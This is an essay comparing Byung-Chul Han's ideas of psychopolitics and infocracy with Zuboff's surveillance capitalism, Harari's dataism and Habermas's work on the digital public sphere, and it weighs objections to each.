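# Byung-Chul Han compared with Zuboff, Harari and Habermas on the power of data

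## Han's account of psychopolitics and infocracy

Byung-Chul Han is a Korean-born philosopher who lives in Berlin and writes short books in German about power, work and digital technology. More than twenty of them have come out in English since 2015 (Mackay, 2026, *Byung-Chul Han and Contemporary Culture*). Han's central claim about the digital age is that power now works through people's sense of being free. He thinks this power is turning democracy into what he calls "infocracy", in which information warfare and data processing displace public argument.

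Three other writers have given well-known accounts of the same developments. Shoshana Zuboff, an American social psychologist, describes surveillance capitalism, an economy that uses human experience as raw material for predicting and shaping behaviour. Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, describes dataism, the creed that the universe consists of data flows and that the value of anything depends on what it contributes to data processing. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, is known for his work on the public sphere, the space in which citizens form opinions on common matters through open argument. Late in his career, he asked how digital platforms affect it.

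Han published his main idea in *Psychopolitik* in 2014, two years before the English edition of Harari's *Homo Deus* and four years before Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which appeared in German in 2018 and in English in 2019. His *Infokratie* came out in 2021, so it could respond to both of them and to Habermas's earlier work, but not to Habermas's 2022 book on the new structural transformation of the public sphere. *Infokratie* quotes Zuboff once, from the German edition, and Habermas often, including a 2020 interview. It does not cite Harari, although dataism is one of its main targets.

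### The break with Foucault

Han builds his argument against Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who traced modern power to prisons, barracks, schools and factories. Foucault's emblem for this power was the panopticon, a prison design in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell but the inmates cannot see the guard. They never know when they are being watched, so they behave as though they always are. Cells isolate them, and drill makes their bodies "docile", meaning usable and trainable. In *Infocracia*, the Spanish edition of *Infokratie*, Han (2022) accepts this as a description of industrial capitalism, which needed bodies for their energy.

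Han argues that the disciplinary regime has been replaced by an information regime, in which information and its processing by algorithms and AI determine social, economic and political life. Power now comes from access to information rather than from owning the means of production. Prison cells don't serve this regime, because an isolated prisoner communicates with nobody and produces no data. It has to connect people instead, and the more they communicate, the more complete its record of them becomes. People post, share and present themselves without being forced, out of what feels like an inner need. Han calls this the digital panopticon, a prison whose inmates shackle themselves by communicating.

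In Foucault's prison, the awareness of being watched kept inmates obedient. Han reverses this, and the rest of his account depends on the reversal. *Byung-Chul Han’s Theory of Negative Politics* (Reyes, 2026) quotes his claim from the English edition: "it is the feeling of freedom that secures the rule of the regime".

Han uses "psychopolitics" for power that steers people through their wishes and feelings instead of disciplining their bodies. It "works through pleasing and fulfilling", he writes in a passage that Kelly (2019) highlights in *Psychopolitics*, a review of the English edition of the 2014 book. Nudges, recommendations and like buttons give people very little to rebel against, unlike an order they can disobey or a guard they can hate. The earlier book goes further and places the whole conflict inside the person. People drive themselves to perform, so that each is "master and slave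 in one", and those who fail feel ashamed of themselves and don't challenge the system.

The smart home is one of Han's own examples. A household buys a robot vacuum cleaner to avoid a chore, but the machine has to map the rooms to clean them, so it also produces a plan of the flat. A voice assistant has to pick up voices, and a bed with networked sensors records through the night. The residents bought the equipment themselves, and nobody forced them to. If they want to resist, they have no order to disobey, and unplugging the vacuum cleaner means sweeping the floor. With each refusal they lose a convenience, while the regime is hardly affected.

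Han ends his analysis a little early. If a flat's floor plan is sent outside the home, it goes to a company with an address, lawyers and, in many countries, a regulator. The household may therefore have a legal target for resistance even if it finds none in daily life.

### Is the exposure voluntary?

Much of Han's account depends on people exposing themselves willingly, but many do so because they have to. A courier carries a tracking app because the work comes through it, not out of an inner need to be seen. A freelancer keeps a public profile because clients look for one, and a teenager joins whatever platform the rest of the class uses. Kelly points to the wave of worker resistance against Uber Eats and Deliveroo and finds it hard to see what critics gain by giving up the notion of class. Reyes cites a similar complaint from the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, that a top manager and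 a precarious worker alone at home with a computer are not both master and slave in the same sense.

Han can partly answer this objection. He says only that the exposure feels free, not that it is free, and he would readily agree that consent under pressure is a poor sort of freedom, so pointing out the pressure does not refute him. But the courier *feels* the pressure, and where people feel it, their sense of freedom cannot be what makes them comply. They comply because they need an income, and they can direct their resistance at the company that sets the terms.

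Reyes tries to defend the wider claim. Reyes concedes that Han writes from the experience of South Korea and Germany, but argues that people in poor countries also strive for the expensive phone and the flawless skin, perhaps harder than anyone. That may be true, but it shows only that the wish is widespread, not that it rules them. Reyes is more convincing in suggesting that psychopolitics overlaps with older kinds of domination, by states and employers, without replacing them. Han leaves room for this when he says that bodies have largely escaped discipline "at least" in Western information capitalism. On this reading, his theory best fits people who could easily leave a platform but stay.

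### The digital unconscious

A smart home records what its residents do. Han argues that such records can also reveal what people do not know about themselves. He draws on the critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote that the film camera had opened up an "optical unconscious" by using close-ups and slow motion to show tiny movements that the eye misses. Han compares big data and AI to a magnifying glass that reveals a "digital unconscious", made up of patterns in the instincts and emotions that precede conscious action. He argues that the information regime can use these patterns to influence people without their being aware of it.

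The "psycho" in psychopolitics refers to the use of data to profile personalities. The disciplinary regime had only demographic information, which is enough to manage a population. Smartphone owners supply their phones with data every hour, and this data yields a personality profile of each owner. Han believes that such profiles can predict a person's behaviour better than a friend could. Campaigns use them for microtargeting, which means sending people different messages based on data about them. His example is Cambridge Analytica, the British data firm that boasted of its part in Donald Trump's 2016 victory.

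Han makes two separate claims here, that software can detect regularities a person is unaware of and that someone can use them to change what the person does. The first may well be true, but the second does not follow from it. Benjamin's camera showed how a hand moves without controlling the movement. Han supports the second claim only with the camera analogy and the industry's boasts. In a line that Kelly quotes from the 2014 book, Han is more careful even about the first claim, writing only that it is "possible" that big data can read desires people do not know they have.

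### From the book to infocracy

*Infokratie* places these techniques at the end of a history of media that begins with the printed book. Han follows Habermas in tying the democratic public sphere to a reading public, and he borrows an example from the book culture of nineteenth-century America. In 1854 Stephen Douglas spoke against Abraham Lincoln for three hours, Lincoln had three hours to answer, and Douglas then replied for another hour. Audiences sat through the whole debate and followed complicated sentences on complicated subjects.

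Drawing largely on the American media critic Neil Postman, Han argues that television ended that. A few people broadcast to millions who cannot answer back. Speaking times shrink, performance counts for more than argument, and an actor, Ronald Reagan, becomes president. Han calls this stage "mediocracy". Despite its faults, it kept everyone's attention on the same things.

The smartphone turns spectators into senders. Producing information now costs almost nothing, so anyone can make fake news in bulk, which the infrastructure of the television age did not allow. Bots pose as citizens and make opinions look more widely supported than they are. Microtargeted advertisements reach one group of voters without the others seeing them, so the public can no longer observe itself. Han updates Postman's warning that people were amusing themselves to death by arguing that they now communicate themselves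 to death.

In Han's account, information crowds out argument because it moves faster. Information depends on surprise and goes stale almost at once. Argument is slow because it requires looking back and ahead and listening to objections. When communication speeds up, feelings win because they are quicker than reasons, and a false report has its effect before anyone has finished checking it. Han concludes that fighting such reports with the truth is bound to fail. The contrast he draws depends partly on his choice of examples. He compares a showpiece debate of 1854 with an ordinary tweet, but the party newspapers of the 1850s would have been a fairer match for the tweet.

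In the book, Han also uses "infocracy" for a future government of experts and computer scientists who would settle public questions from data, which he says is what the dataists hope for. This fits poorly with the other use, because information war is noisy and administration by data would be nearly silent, but neither requires people to give each other reasons.

### Information against truth

Han's political argument rests on a contrast between information and truth. He describes information as additive, meaning that it can accumulate endlessly without forming a coherent whole. Truth, in his account, is narrative and exclusive. It connects events, rules out alternatives and lasts, so it gives people a sense of where they stand. Han also argues that every piece of information carries the suspicion that things might be otherwise, so more information creates more distrust and leaves people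 well informed but disoriented. He gives the example of the pandemic, when daily case numbers made people more uncertain without explaining anything, and conspiracy theories flourished because they offered explanations.

Han considers fake news worse than lying, because a liar knows the truth and still has to take it into account. He describes Trump as indifferent to whether a statement is true, and argues that this indifference wears away the distinction between truth and lies. Han calls the result a new nihilism.

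A conspiracy theory fits Han's description of truth rather well, which is a problem for his account. Such a theory is a narrative that removes uncertainty and gives its believers orientation and company. Han rightly calls these theories fictional, but that judgment relies on factual correctness, and he has just said that truth is more than correctness. He could reply that correctness is necessary for truth but not sufficient. That would repair the contrast, but he would then have to accept that fact-checking matters a good deal, because it is how people distinguish a story that orients them from one that misleads them.

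### Remedies, and whether they make a politics

Han's remedies are mostly habits: listening, contemplation and silence. He sees the crisis of democracy as above all a crisis of listening, because an opinion only becomes part of a discussion when its holder lets someone else question it. Contemplation is an older theme. Reyes traces it to *The Scent of Time*, where Han treats it as a pause that gives action its meaning. In *Psychopolitics*, Han praises the "idiot", who can keep silent because he is unconnected and uninformed.

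The most political of Han's remedies is the courage to tell the truth. Here he draws on Foucault, whose late lectures distinguish two principles of Greek democracy. *Isegoria* is every citizen's right to speak. *Parrhesia* is saying what one holds to be true, out of care for the community and at one's own risk, as Socrates did until he was executed for it. Han writes that without people who do this, democracy slides towards infocracy.

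A few pages later Han withdraws this remedy. He argues that the digital cave has no outside, so no one can do what Plato's freed prisoner did and leave, see the light and return to tell the others. Telling the truth is a revolutionary act in a totalitarian state built on a lie, but in the information society it gets lost in the noise. Han concludes that the age of truth is over and that it was a brief episode. Taken strictly, this ending rules out the remedy and leaves it unclear what Han hoped to achieve by publishing the book.

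Elmore (2026), in the sympathetic essay *Why Is Digital Freedom Making Us Exhausted and Sad?*, says that Han builds no system and offers no programme. Reyes rejects the charge that Han is anti-political and assembles a "negative politics" from remarks scattered over many of his books. It includes contemplation, shared rituals, listening, truth-telling and rage, which Han understands as the capacity to interrupt a state of affairs and begin a new one. People would first withdraw from constant production and connection, then contest the order that demands them. Reyes acknowledges that the market can absorb any of these practices. Han himself once admitted, "I wanted to work towards some solutions, but I only described further problems."

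Reyes's best case is the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, whose news site Rappler investigated President Rodrigo Duterte's drug war and the disinformation around it. The administration brought charges against her, police arrested her, and in 2021 she won the Nobel Peace Prize. Her case is evidence against the end of *Infokratie*, because her truth-telling did not vanish in the noise. She also had the support of a newsroom. Han's list of virtues leaves out such organisations, and *Infokratie* does not discuss who should own data or what a law should forbid. Reyes shows that a reader can develop a politics from Han's work, though Han himself offers something closer to an ethics for the people who would take part in it.

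### The Barcelona speech

Han's remarks on 17 November 2026 seem to point elsewhere. He warned that technology without political control and ethical values can take on a monstrous form and enslave people, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Filozof Byung-Chul Han'a İspanya'daki Ramon Llull Üniversitesince fahri doktora verildi*. He was speaking in a Barcelona basilica, where Ramon Llull University was giving him an honorary doctorate on the joint proposal of its architecture and philosophy faculties. He suited the speech to the occasion by calling for an "architecture of the soul" through which people could rediscover meaning and human bonds.

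Han's warning about technology without political control sounds like a change of mind from the last page of *Infokratie*. If the digital cave has no outside, nobody is in a position to control it, yet the warning implies that political control is possible. His account of slavery has also changed, from people enslaving themselves in 2014 to technology enslaving them in the Barcelona remarks.

If Han's position has changed, it changed before the Barcelona speech. He had already attacked uncontrolled digitalisation when he accepted the Princess of Asturias Award in Oviedo in October 2025, according to La Nación's *Byung-Chul Han, al recibir el Premio Princesa de Asturias* (2025), and his book in praise of hope, *The Spirit of Hope*, had come out in English in 2024. His diagnosis has also changed little. In July 2026 he was still saying that social media endanger democracy by fragmenting reality,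 as RTP's *Byung-Chul Han vê democracia em risco com as redes sociais* (2026) reports. His newest book recommends attention and courtesy, according to Tomàs's *El respeto, el antídoto de Byung-Chul Han ante tanta desvergüenza* (2026). The rest of the Barcelona speech is similar in praising shared narratives, and the family as the place where a soul takes root in a community.

Since 2021, Han has conceded in principle that politics could govern technology. This matters because it gives resistance the target that psychopolitics had taken away. In Anadolu Ajansı's report, though, he names no law, regulator or company, and the remedy he dwells on is still spiritual.

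## Zuboff and Harari on who or what rules through data

Zuboff begins her history of digital power with decisions that managers at one company, Google, made in the early 2000s. Her account gives people who oppose that power a specific target, which Han's psychopolitics takes away.

### From search logs to steered behaviour

Google's search engine recorded the words people typed, along with how they spelled them, what they clicked and how long they stayed. The company first treated this extra data as waste, then found that it could use it to improve the search engine. Zuboff does not object to this use, because all the data users gave up went into giving them better results.

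Zuboff traces the problem to the dot-com crash. Investors wanted revenue, so Google began using its logs to also predict which advertisement a particular user would click. Zuboff calls such data behavioural surplus, meaning data about users beyond what a company needs to provide its service. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

Software turns the surplus into "prediction products", which are calculations of what people will do now, soon or later. Companies trade them in "behavioural futures markets", where buyers in effect bet on what other people will do. Advertisers were the first buyers. Zuboff thinks users who don't pay are only the source of the raw material, a lesser role than being the product, as a popular saying describes them.

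Companies competed to make better predictions, which took more data and more varied data, so they extended their collection from the search box to phones, cars and bedrooms. Eventually, Zuboff argues, they found that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. *Pokémon Go*, a phone game that people play in real streets, led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain said that even if his technology influenced only five per cent of people, those people would be doing something they otherwise wouldn't have done. Such remarks are evidence of what the industry wants, but weaker evidence that it succeeds.

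Zuboff calls the resulting power instrumentarian. It is the power to know and shape behaviour through connected devices, without terror or ideology. The companies that hold it don't care what people believe, as long as they click or buy as predicted.

### Abolition by law

In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, Zuboff (2022) presents surveillance capitalism as a rival to democratic government. She describes four stages in which companies turned human behaviour into a commodity, gathered most of the knowledge and computing power that could exploit it, learned to influence people at a distance, and came to dominate systems that governments depend on. Her example of the last stage is the pandemic, when European governments wanted apps to trace infections, but Apple and Google controlled the phones and could set the terms.

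Zuboff thinks the law should abolish the secret, massive-scale extraction of data about people, because she doesn't think regulation can repair the harm. She argues that societies abolished slavery and child labour rather than regulating them into an acceptable form. Fact-checking and content moderation come too late, in her view, because the harm has already happened. A ban on extraction would not restrict free speech, since it would apply to taking data and not to what anyone says. She welcomes the European Union's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act as a beginning, along with campaigns to outlaw surveillance-based advertising.

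The word "secret" weakens this proposal. If a company stated plainly what it collects and asked each user to agree, Han would expect most of them to agree and to feel free in doing so. Zuboff, who describes a condition of "no exit", can answer that consent means little when people cannot do without the service. But then secrecy is no longer the main offence, and a law that forbade only hidden collection would leave most of the business intact. A ban on surveillance advertising avoids this problem because it removes the profit whether or not users have agreed.

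Shivdeep Grewal raises a different difficulty in Blue Labyrinths' *Intimations of Dystopia*. Zuboff traces the decay of democracy to surveillance capitalism, but surveillance capitalism also flourished under Barack Obama, so it cannot by itself explain the populism that followed. Her own book suggests the opposite order of events. The American government set privacy aside after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the companies took advantage. She half concedes this in the first sentence of the 2022 article: "Surveillance capitalism is what happened when US democracy stood down." This order of events also helps her case for a legal remedy, because if political decisions let surveillance capitalism grow, they may also be able to restrain it.

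### Skinner, Pentland and the ghostly voice

Han accepts much of this. On the first page of *Infocracy*, he writes that the information regime is tied to an information capitalism that is becoming surveillance capitalism and reducing people to data and consumer cattle.

He and Zuboff also both argue against B. F. Skinner and Alex Pentland. Skinner, the American behaviourist, wanted psychology to study observable behaviour and give up the idea of inner freedom. Pentland, who directed the Human Dynamics Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a "social physics", a science of society built from records of what people do. His researchers fitted people with "sociometers", sensors that logged their behaviour down to their body language. Pentland hoped that such data would provide a god's-eye view from which to solve society's problems, and wrote in 2014 that the means to contain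 the next flu pandemic already existed. He saw doubts about privacy as one of the main obstacles.

For Zuboff, Skinner's view of people suits a company that sells outcomes. Such a company needs to know whether a customer will buy something, but needn't know what the purchase means to them. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* she presents Pentland as having found the instruments Skinner lacked. Han is more concerned with what happens to argument between citizens. He quotes Pentland's remark that scientists can observe humans just as they observe apes or bees. Bees don't ask each other to justify claims, so a science that studies people in the same way leaves out the reasons citizens give each other.

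Han traces the wish to do without discussion to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, whom he calls the first dataist. Rousseau thought that citizens would find the general will more reliably if each formed an opinion alone. The comparison is strained, because Rousseau's citizens knowingly cast votes, whereas Pentland's subjects supply data just by going about their day.

Han answers the behaviourists by quoting Zuboff's defence of the will. She calls on people to be indignant at what they are losing and to defend each person's expectation of being the author of their own life. Han then remarks that this will sound to the dataists like a ghostly voice from a past age. They would side with Foucault, who imagined that "man", a recent invention, might vanish like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea.

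It is hard to tell how much of this Han believes. For several pages he has presented the dataists' views with phrases such as "they would claim". But he uses no such phrase for the chapter's last image, in which the sea has become a sea of data and the human being dissolves in it. He seems to admire Zuboff's appeal but to doubt that anyone is left to answer it.

### Companies or a system

The difference between Han and Zuboff is easiest to see in their descriptions of the smart home. In Han's account, the household cannot find anyone to disobey. Zuboff examines the contracts that customers must accept. Two researchers at the University of London calculated that the buyer of a single Nest thermostat, made by a company that Google's parent owned, would have to review nearly a thousand contracts if the device were connected to the other products and apps around it. A customer who refused the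 terms would lose the updates that kept the thermostat reliable, and could end up with frozen pipes. Zuboff argues that people keep using such products because they are dependent, resigned or uninformed, and that the companies have worked to keep them so. She cites a 2015 survey in which 91 per cent of respondents disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for collecting their data without their knowledge.

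That result suggests that many of these people comply without the untroubled sense of freedom Han describes. It doesn't refute him, since he could reply that the same people went on using the services. Han knows that companies hide things. He writes that transparency has a dark engine room and that people are surrendering to an algorithmic black box, but he doesn't ask who has access to what is hidden.

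Zuboff and Han disagree more deeply about technology. When reporters questioned Google in 2009 about keeping people's search histories, its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, replied that search engines do retain information for some time. Zuboff objects that they retain it because of surveillance capitalism, not because the technology requires it. She sees technology as a puppet with economics pulling the strings. Han writes that the medium is domination, and that every fundamental change of media brings a new regime. He adapts a saying by the German jurist Carl Schmitt to argue that the sovereign is now whoever commands the information on the network.

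A publicly funded search engine that carried no advertisements and deleted its logs each night would meet nearly all of Zuboff's objections. Han would still object that people used it to find quick, disconnected pieces of information instead of a coherent account. But Han cannot easily explain why the same network supports such different practices under different owners and laws. Zuboff, for her part, has to account for China, where, as she writes herself, the state has built digital systems of control for its own purposes, and these would remain without the profit motive.

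The dispute between Zuboff and Han over totalitarianism is partly about the word itself. Zuboff argues that instrumentarian power is close to the opposite of totalitarian power. Totalitarian rulers used violence and wanted to possess people from within, while surveillance capitalists have a market project and no interest in anyone's soul. She thinks that calling Google totalitarian makes it harder to see how its power works and to resist it. Han calls dataism a totalitarianism without ideology. He means that dataism, like the old ideologies, aims at total knowledge, but pursues it through calculation and offers no story about history. In his account, it also leaves people in swarms that follow influencers instead of forming them into an obedient mass behind a leader.

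Han and Zuboff agree that the new power lacks terror and doctrine, but Han keeps the old name because he thinks the ambition to know everything is what matters. Zuboff's choice is more useful to a lawmaker, because it is hard to see what a statute could do about an ambition, whereas it can forbid a company to collect or sell something.

### Morozov's objection

The technology writer Evgeny Morozov thinks Zuboff focuses so much on surveillance that she neglects capitalism. Morozov (2019) notes in *Capitalism’s New Clothes* that Marxists at the magazine *Monthly Review* had used the term "surveillance capitalism" before her, and more critically. She compares asking Google to protect privacy to "asking a giraffe to shorten its neck", and he points out that no policy has ever done that to a giraffe.

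*Capitalism's new clothes*, a detailed Spanish summary by cristobalrn (2021), sets out Morozov's main argument, which is about causes. Zuboff says that companies extract data and modify behaviour because surveillance capitalism has imperatives of its own, which now override the older ones. Morozov objects that this is circular, because her only explanation for why companies follow these imperatives is that surveillance capitalism requires it. His simpler explanation is that technology companies want long-term profit, like any others, and collect data where it helps. Amazon uses what it learns from its Kindle readers both to recommend books and to sell advertising, so it fits neither Zuboff's good model nor her bad one. Uber lost billions of dollars a year, but its investors kept funding it because they hoped it would outlast its rivals, and it used data to help it do so.

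Morozov is right about the circularity, but his own explanation is so general that it explains little about Google in particular. The profit motive existed both before and after 2001. Behavioural surplus explains where the money came from, and Zuboff could keep that part of her theory while giving up the claim that a new economic order has replaced the old one. She claims only that profit and competition now operate within a new logic, not that they have stopped mattering.

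One of Morozov's complaints was that Zuboff was too fond of Apple and too attached to the rights of individual consumers. Her 2022 article also addresses this, whether or not she had him in mind. She now counts Apple among the surveillance giants and argues, following Hannah Arendt, that only a society can guarantee anyone's rights. She still doesn't take up his larger proposal, that people might own data in common and build an internet based on cooperation instead of profit.

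Morozov objects to Zuboff that Google can influence people only because it owns the machinery that indexes the web. The objection applies even more strongly to Han, because he no longer counts ownership of the means of production as the source of power. Zuboff herself counted 24 companies running 320 giant data centres in 2017, and some of those companies were also laying their own undersea cables. Companies get access to information on that scale by owning such infrastructure. According to cristobalrn, Morozov also complains that Zuboff neglects class, so that a shopper with a voice assistant gets more attention than a worker in an Amazon warehouse. Kelly makes a similar complaint about Han.

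Morozov suggests that Zuboff's real target may be a kind of dataism aimed at modifying behaviour, rather than capitalism or surveillance. That would bring her close to Han and to Harari, who made the word "dataism" famous.

### Harari's dataism

Hardly anyone seizes power in Harari's *Homo Deus*, published in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. Its last chapter is about dataism, and the argument for this creed begins with biology. An algorithm is a method for turning inputs into decisions. Harari writes that many biologists now regard organisms as algorithms too, and feelings as calculations that evolved to help animals choose food and mates. If that is correct, a brain and a computer do the same kind of work, and whichever does it better has the stronger claim to decide.

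Harari places this in a long history of authority. People once looked to gods for guidance. Under humanism they consulted their own feelings, on the view that the voter knows best and the customer is always right. Under Dataism they consult the data. His example is Angelina Jolie, who had a double mastectomy in 2013, while she was healthy, because a genetic test had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. In his account, people hand over one decision after another because the advice is good, until the system that processes the data is in charge.

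A patient who acts on a sound test is a harder case for Han than the like button, because the patient is not deceived. Some deference to data is reasonable, and Han offers no way to tell it from the kind he fears.

Harari also uses "dataism" to mean a creed about the whole universe, while Han uses it to mean the belief that data can give total knowledge and replace argument. David Brooks, a *New York Times* columnist, used the word before either of them, writing in February 2013 that "data-ism" was the rising philosophy of the day. Han attacked dataism in *Psychopolitik* the following year, before *Homo Deus* was published in any language, so Brooks is a more likely source for him than Harari.

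How much of the creed Harari accepts is disputed. Spiekermann (2022), in *Why Harari might not be the best political advisor you can pick*, reports a content analysis of *Homo Deus* from WU Vienna. Four coders examined 286 passages on technology and people. They judged that Harari shared a reductive view of humans in 75 per cent of 118 claims, and an inflated view of technology in 92 per cent of 60. His tone was mostly neutral. Spiekermann concludes that he fully accepts transhumanism, the programme of using technology to surpass human nature, and that he discusses no alternatives, such as engineering that starts from human values.

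The figures depend on how the coders distinguished Harari's own beliefs from beliefs he reports. Spiekermann presents as Harari's belief a sentence about what "techno-humanism hopes" to achieve, though the sentence explicitly attributes the hope to techno-humanism. Another passage presented as his belief warns that humans are "in danger of losing their value". Harari explains creeds from their believers' point of view, much as Han does when he speaks for the dataists, and a reader can easily lose track of whose view is being stated. In *Homo Deus*, Harari also calls a critical examination of dataism an urgent task, and he closes the book by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms. Spiekermann's complaint about tone still has some force, because after several hundred pages of confident forecasts a reader may not give much weight to a question at the end.

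Spiekermann also argues that the biology is wrong. Thinking constantly alters the body, so mind and body cannot be separated the way software and hardware can. Information in the engineer's sense also differs from information that someone has understood, a distinction Han would readily accept.

### Stories, and Harari's later view

Harari and Han both think stories hold societies together. For Harari, money, nations and gods are useful fictions that let millions of strangers cooperate because they all believe the same thing. Han, however, thinks a story can convey truth, and this difference leads them to disagree about what dataism is. Harari calls it the latest in a series of religions, while Han says that big data contains no story and that counting has replaced storytelling. Harari's description better fits the people who promote dataism, since a promise to end war and disease with data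 is plainly a story, but Han's better fits the software.

In *Nexus* (2024) Harari moved towards Han on one point. He rejects what he calls the naive view, that more information leads to more truth. He argues that information mainly connects people, and that a horoscope can do that just as well as a fact can. Han concludes that the age of truth is over, but Harari looks to institutions that find and correct their own mistakes, such as science, courts and a free press.

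*Nexus* also gives a different answer to the question of who rules. Harari now stresses that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions and produce ideas on its own, which no printing press could. Computers could therefore join the networks that govern people and pursue goals that nobody intended. Harari proposes that anyone who holds data about a person should have to use it for that person's benefit, as a doctor does, and that no single body should hold all of it. He also wants governments to outlaw bots that pose as people, just as they outlaw counterfeit money. Like Zuboff, he counts on states to enforce such rules, although some states are among the most eager collectors of data.

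## Habermas and Han on the digital public sphere

Zuboff and Harari rely on democratic states, and Jürgen Habermas spent his career asking what such states depend on. His answer was public argument, in which everyone affected by a law can dispute it before others decide. He was born in Düsseldorf on 18 June 1929 and joined the Hitler Youth at ten, according to Prospect's *Obituary* (2026). He died on 14 March 2026. In *Celebrated philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies aged 96*, Dege and Braun (2026) trace his life's work to the question of how to prevent another Holocaust.

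### An argument about a street

Suppose a mother tells a town meeting that the council should close the street outside the school to cars because the fumes are making children ill. By speaking, she claims that her statement is true, that her demand is right and that she means what she says. A shopkeeper who objects can challenge any of these claims. He may doubt that the fumes are the cause, think it unfair that the shops should pay for cleaner air, or suspect that she mainly wants a quiet street because she lives on it. She then owes him a reason, such as the readings from an air monitor, and he may persuade her to settle for closing the street during school hours.

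Habermas calls this communicative action, meaning speech aimed at mutual understanding, in which listeners can challenge any claim and the speaker must then defend it. If the mother had threatened to organise a boycott, she might have got her way, but she would have given the shopkeeper no reason to think she was right.

The two also share many assumptions that neither mentions, such as that children's health matters, that the council has the authority to close streets, and that an air monitor measures something real. Habermas calls this background the lifeworld. People can question any part of it, but not all of it at once, because they need the rest to argue.

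The public sphere extends this kind of argument to a whole country. Millions of people can't meet in one hall, so they depend on newspapers and broadcasters for the issues and competing views. Public argument prepares the decisions that voters, parliaments and courts then make. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) writes that "to argue is to contradict", rejecting the criticism, often made of him, that he imagines politics as a polite seminar. He expects citizens to go on disagreeing about nearly everything except the basic principles of their constitution.

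### From coffee houses to television

Habermas's first book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), recounts how private citizens in the eighteenth century, first in England and then in other countries, began to read about public affairs and judge their governments. Historical Materialism's *Reckoning with Habermas* describes the clubs, newspapers and cafés where they did this as the fabric of an emerging civil society. Habermas argued that this public later decayed as a few owners came to control the media, the welfare state drew government and economy together, and businesses and parties learned to manufacture publicity.

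In a passage that Han quotes in *Infokratie*, Habermas complained that the new broadcast media captivated listeners and viewers while depriving them of the chance to speak and contradict. Pfetsch (2024) points out in *The Decline of Deliberative Democracy in the Age of Digital Capitalism* that he later grew more appreciative of the media, particularly the quality press. By 2022 he thought he had probably been too sceptical about early consumer society. Platforms had by then given audiences the chance to answer back that he once found missing from television, but he had concluded that this was not enough.

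### Everyone an author

Manghani and Winter remark in *Jürgen Habermas & the Digital Transformation of the Political Public Sphere* that Habermas came to the subject late. His 2022 article grew out of his reply to a collection of German essays on his old book, and he admits in the article that he had followed the research only selectively.

Habermas begins by noting that newspapers and broadcasters employ editors to choose and check what they publish, and take responsibility for the result. Platforms leave out this editorial work and give users a blank space to fill. Habermas sees benefits in this as well as dangers. Just as printing made everyone a potential reader, he writes, digitalisation makes everyone a potential author. He mentions the Belarusian women who protested against President Lukashenko, but also the far-right networks that organise with the same tools.

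Platforms let new authors publish without editors but offer no substitute for editing. Communication then spreads across borders to any number of users, while people who agree with each other gather in closed circles and stop hearing objections. Habermas thinks these two tendencies reinforce each other and work against the national press and broadcasting, which used to direct most citizens' attention to the same questions.

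Habermas's main hypothesis is that relying on social media changes how people see the public sphere itself. They write in a space that is neither private nor public by older standards, something like private correspondence that strangers can read and applaud. Suppose a man gets nearly all his news from a channel whose members distrust vaccines, and the evening news contradicts them. He could take the report as a claim addressed to everyone, himself included, and dispute it. Habermas fears that he will see the broadcaster as only a rival group that pretends to speak for everyone. A correction then achieves little, because it comes from the other side. Habermas considers this more serious than the quantity of fake news.

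He uses surveys to show how far media use has shifted. Printed newspapers and magazines reached 60 per cent of Germans in 2005 and 22 per cent in 2020. Among people aged 14 to 29, their reach fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Television held up much better. In a survey of the 28 countries then in the EU at the end of 2019, 77 per cent of respondents named television as a main source of national political news, 49 per cent the internet in general, 36 per cent the press and 20 per cent social media.

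These figures show a decline in print, not necessarily in argument, and platforms cannot be the only cause. Daily newspapers reached 69 per cent of Germans in 1964 and 33 per cent in 2015, and Habermas says that fall began with the arrival of television. He also infers from the 2019 survey that television and radio still gave at least three-quarters of EU voters reliable and varied political information. The closed circles he worries about therefore involved a minority, though he thought it was growing. He says the data to test his main hypothesis are lacking. Researchers find the quality of argument difficult to measure even in a parliamentary committee, and far harder in a whole country.

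Habermas attributes the political crisis mainly to economic causes, though he thinks digital media add to it. In his account, poorer citizens who see no improvement in their lives stop voting, parties then neglect them, and populists eventually mobilise them against the whole system. He connects the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 with political elites' failure over decades to meet the expectations of many citizens.

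### Han's quarrel with the older Habermas

In *Infokratie*, Han argues that Habermas's 1962 book needs a thorough revision because it dates from a time when the electronic mass media were the newest media. Habermas was making such a revision at about the same time as Han's book.

Han himself reaches the harsher conclusion that the net forms no public at all. Broadcasting was built like an amphitheatre, where everyone faced the same stage. On the net, people produce messages in private spaces and send them to other private spaces. Influencers gather followers who buy what they recommend, but Han thinks this relationship cannot produce a political public.

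Han had said much of this in a 2013 essay on digital rationality and the end of communicative action. Suetzl (2017), in *Beyond the Digital Swarm?*, explains Han's contrast between an *Ansammlung*, an accumulation of people, and a *Versammlung*, an assembly that can say "we". In Han's view, internet users form only an *Ansammlung*. In the 2013 essay, Han also asked whether a rationality without discussion might even produce more justice and democracy than Habermas's. By 2021 he attributed that hope to the dataists and defended communicative action against them.

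Technology is only part of Han's explanation. He thinks an intact lifeworld is possible only in a fairly homogeneous society, whose members share values and traditions. Globalisation was already dissolving these, and digital networks speed this up. People who miss a common world then build substitutes online, which Han calls digital tribes. He finds them mainly on the right, where he thinks the need for identity is greatest, though he also sees tribalism in the identity politics of the left.

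Members of such a tribe use information to show where they belong. The shopkeeper at the town meeting could drop his objection and still be a shopkeeper, but a tribe member who gives up a shared belief risks losing his identity, so he ignores facts that contradict it. Han says these beliefs are no longer open to discussion because their holders treat them as sacred.

The listening that Han finds missing from democracy depends on people who can separate their opinions from their identities. He draws on Hannah Arendt's idea that forming an opinion means thinking of absent people who would see the matter differently. He thinks a self-absorbed society is losing this ability offline as well as online, so he gives personalised feeds only a small share of the blame. Communicative action would end, he writes, if people listened only to themselves.

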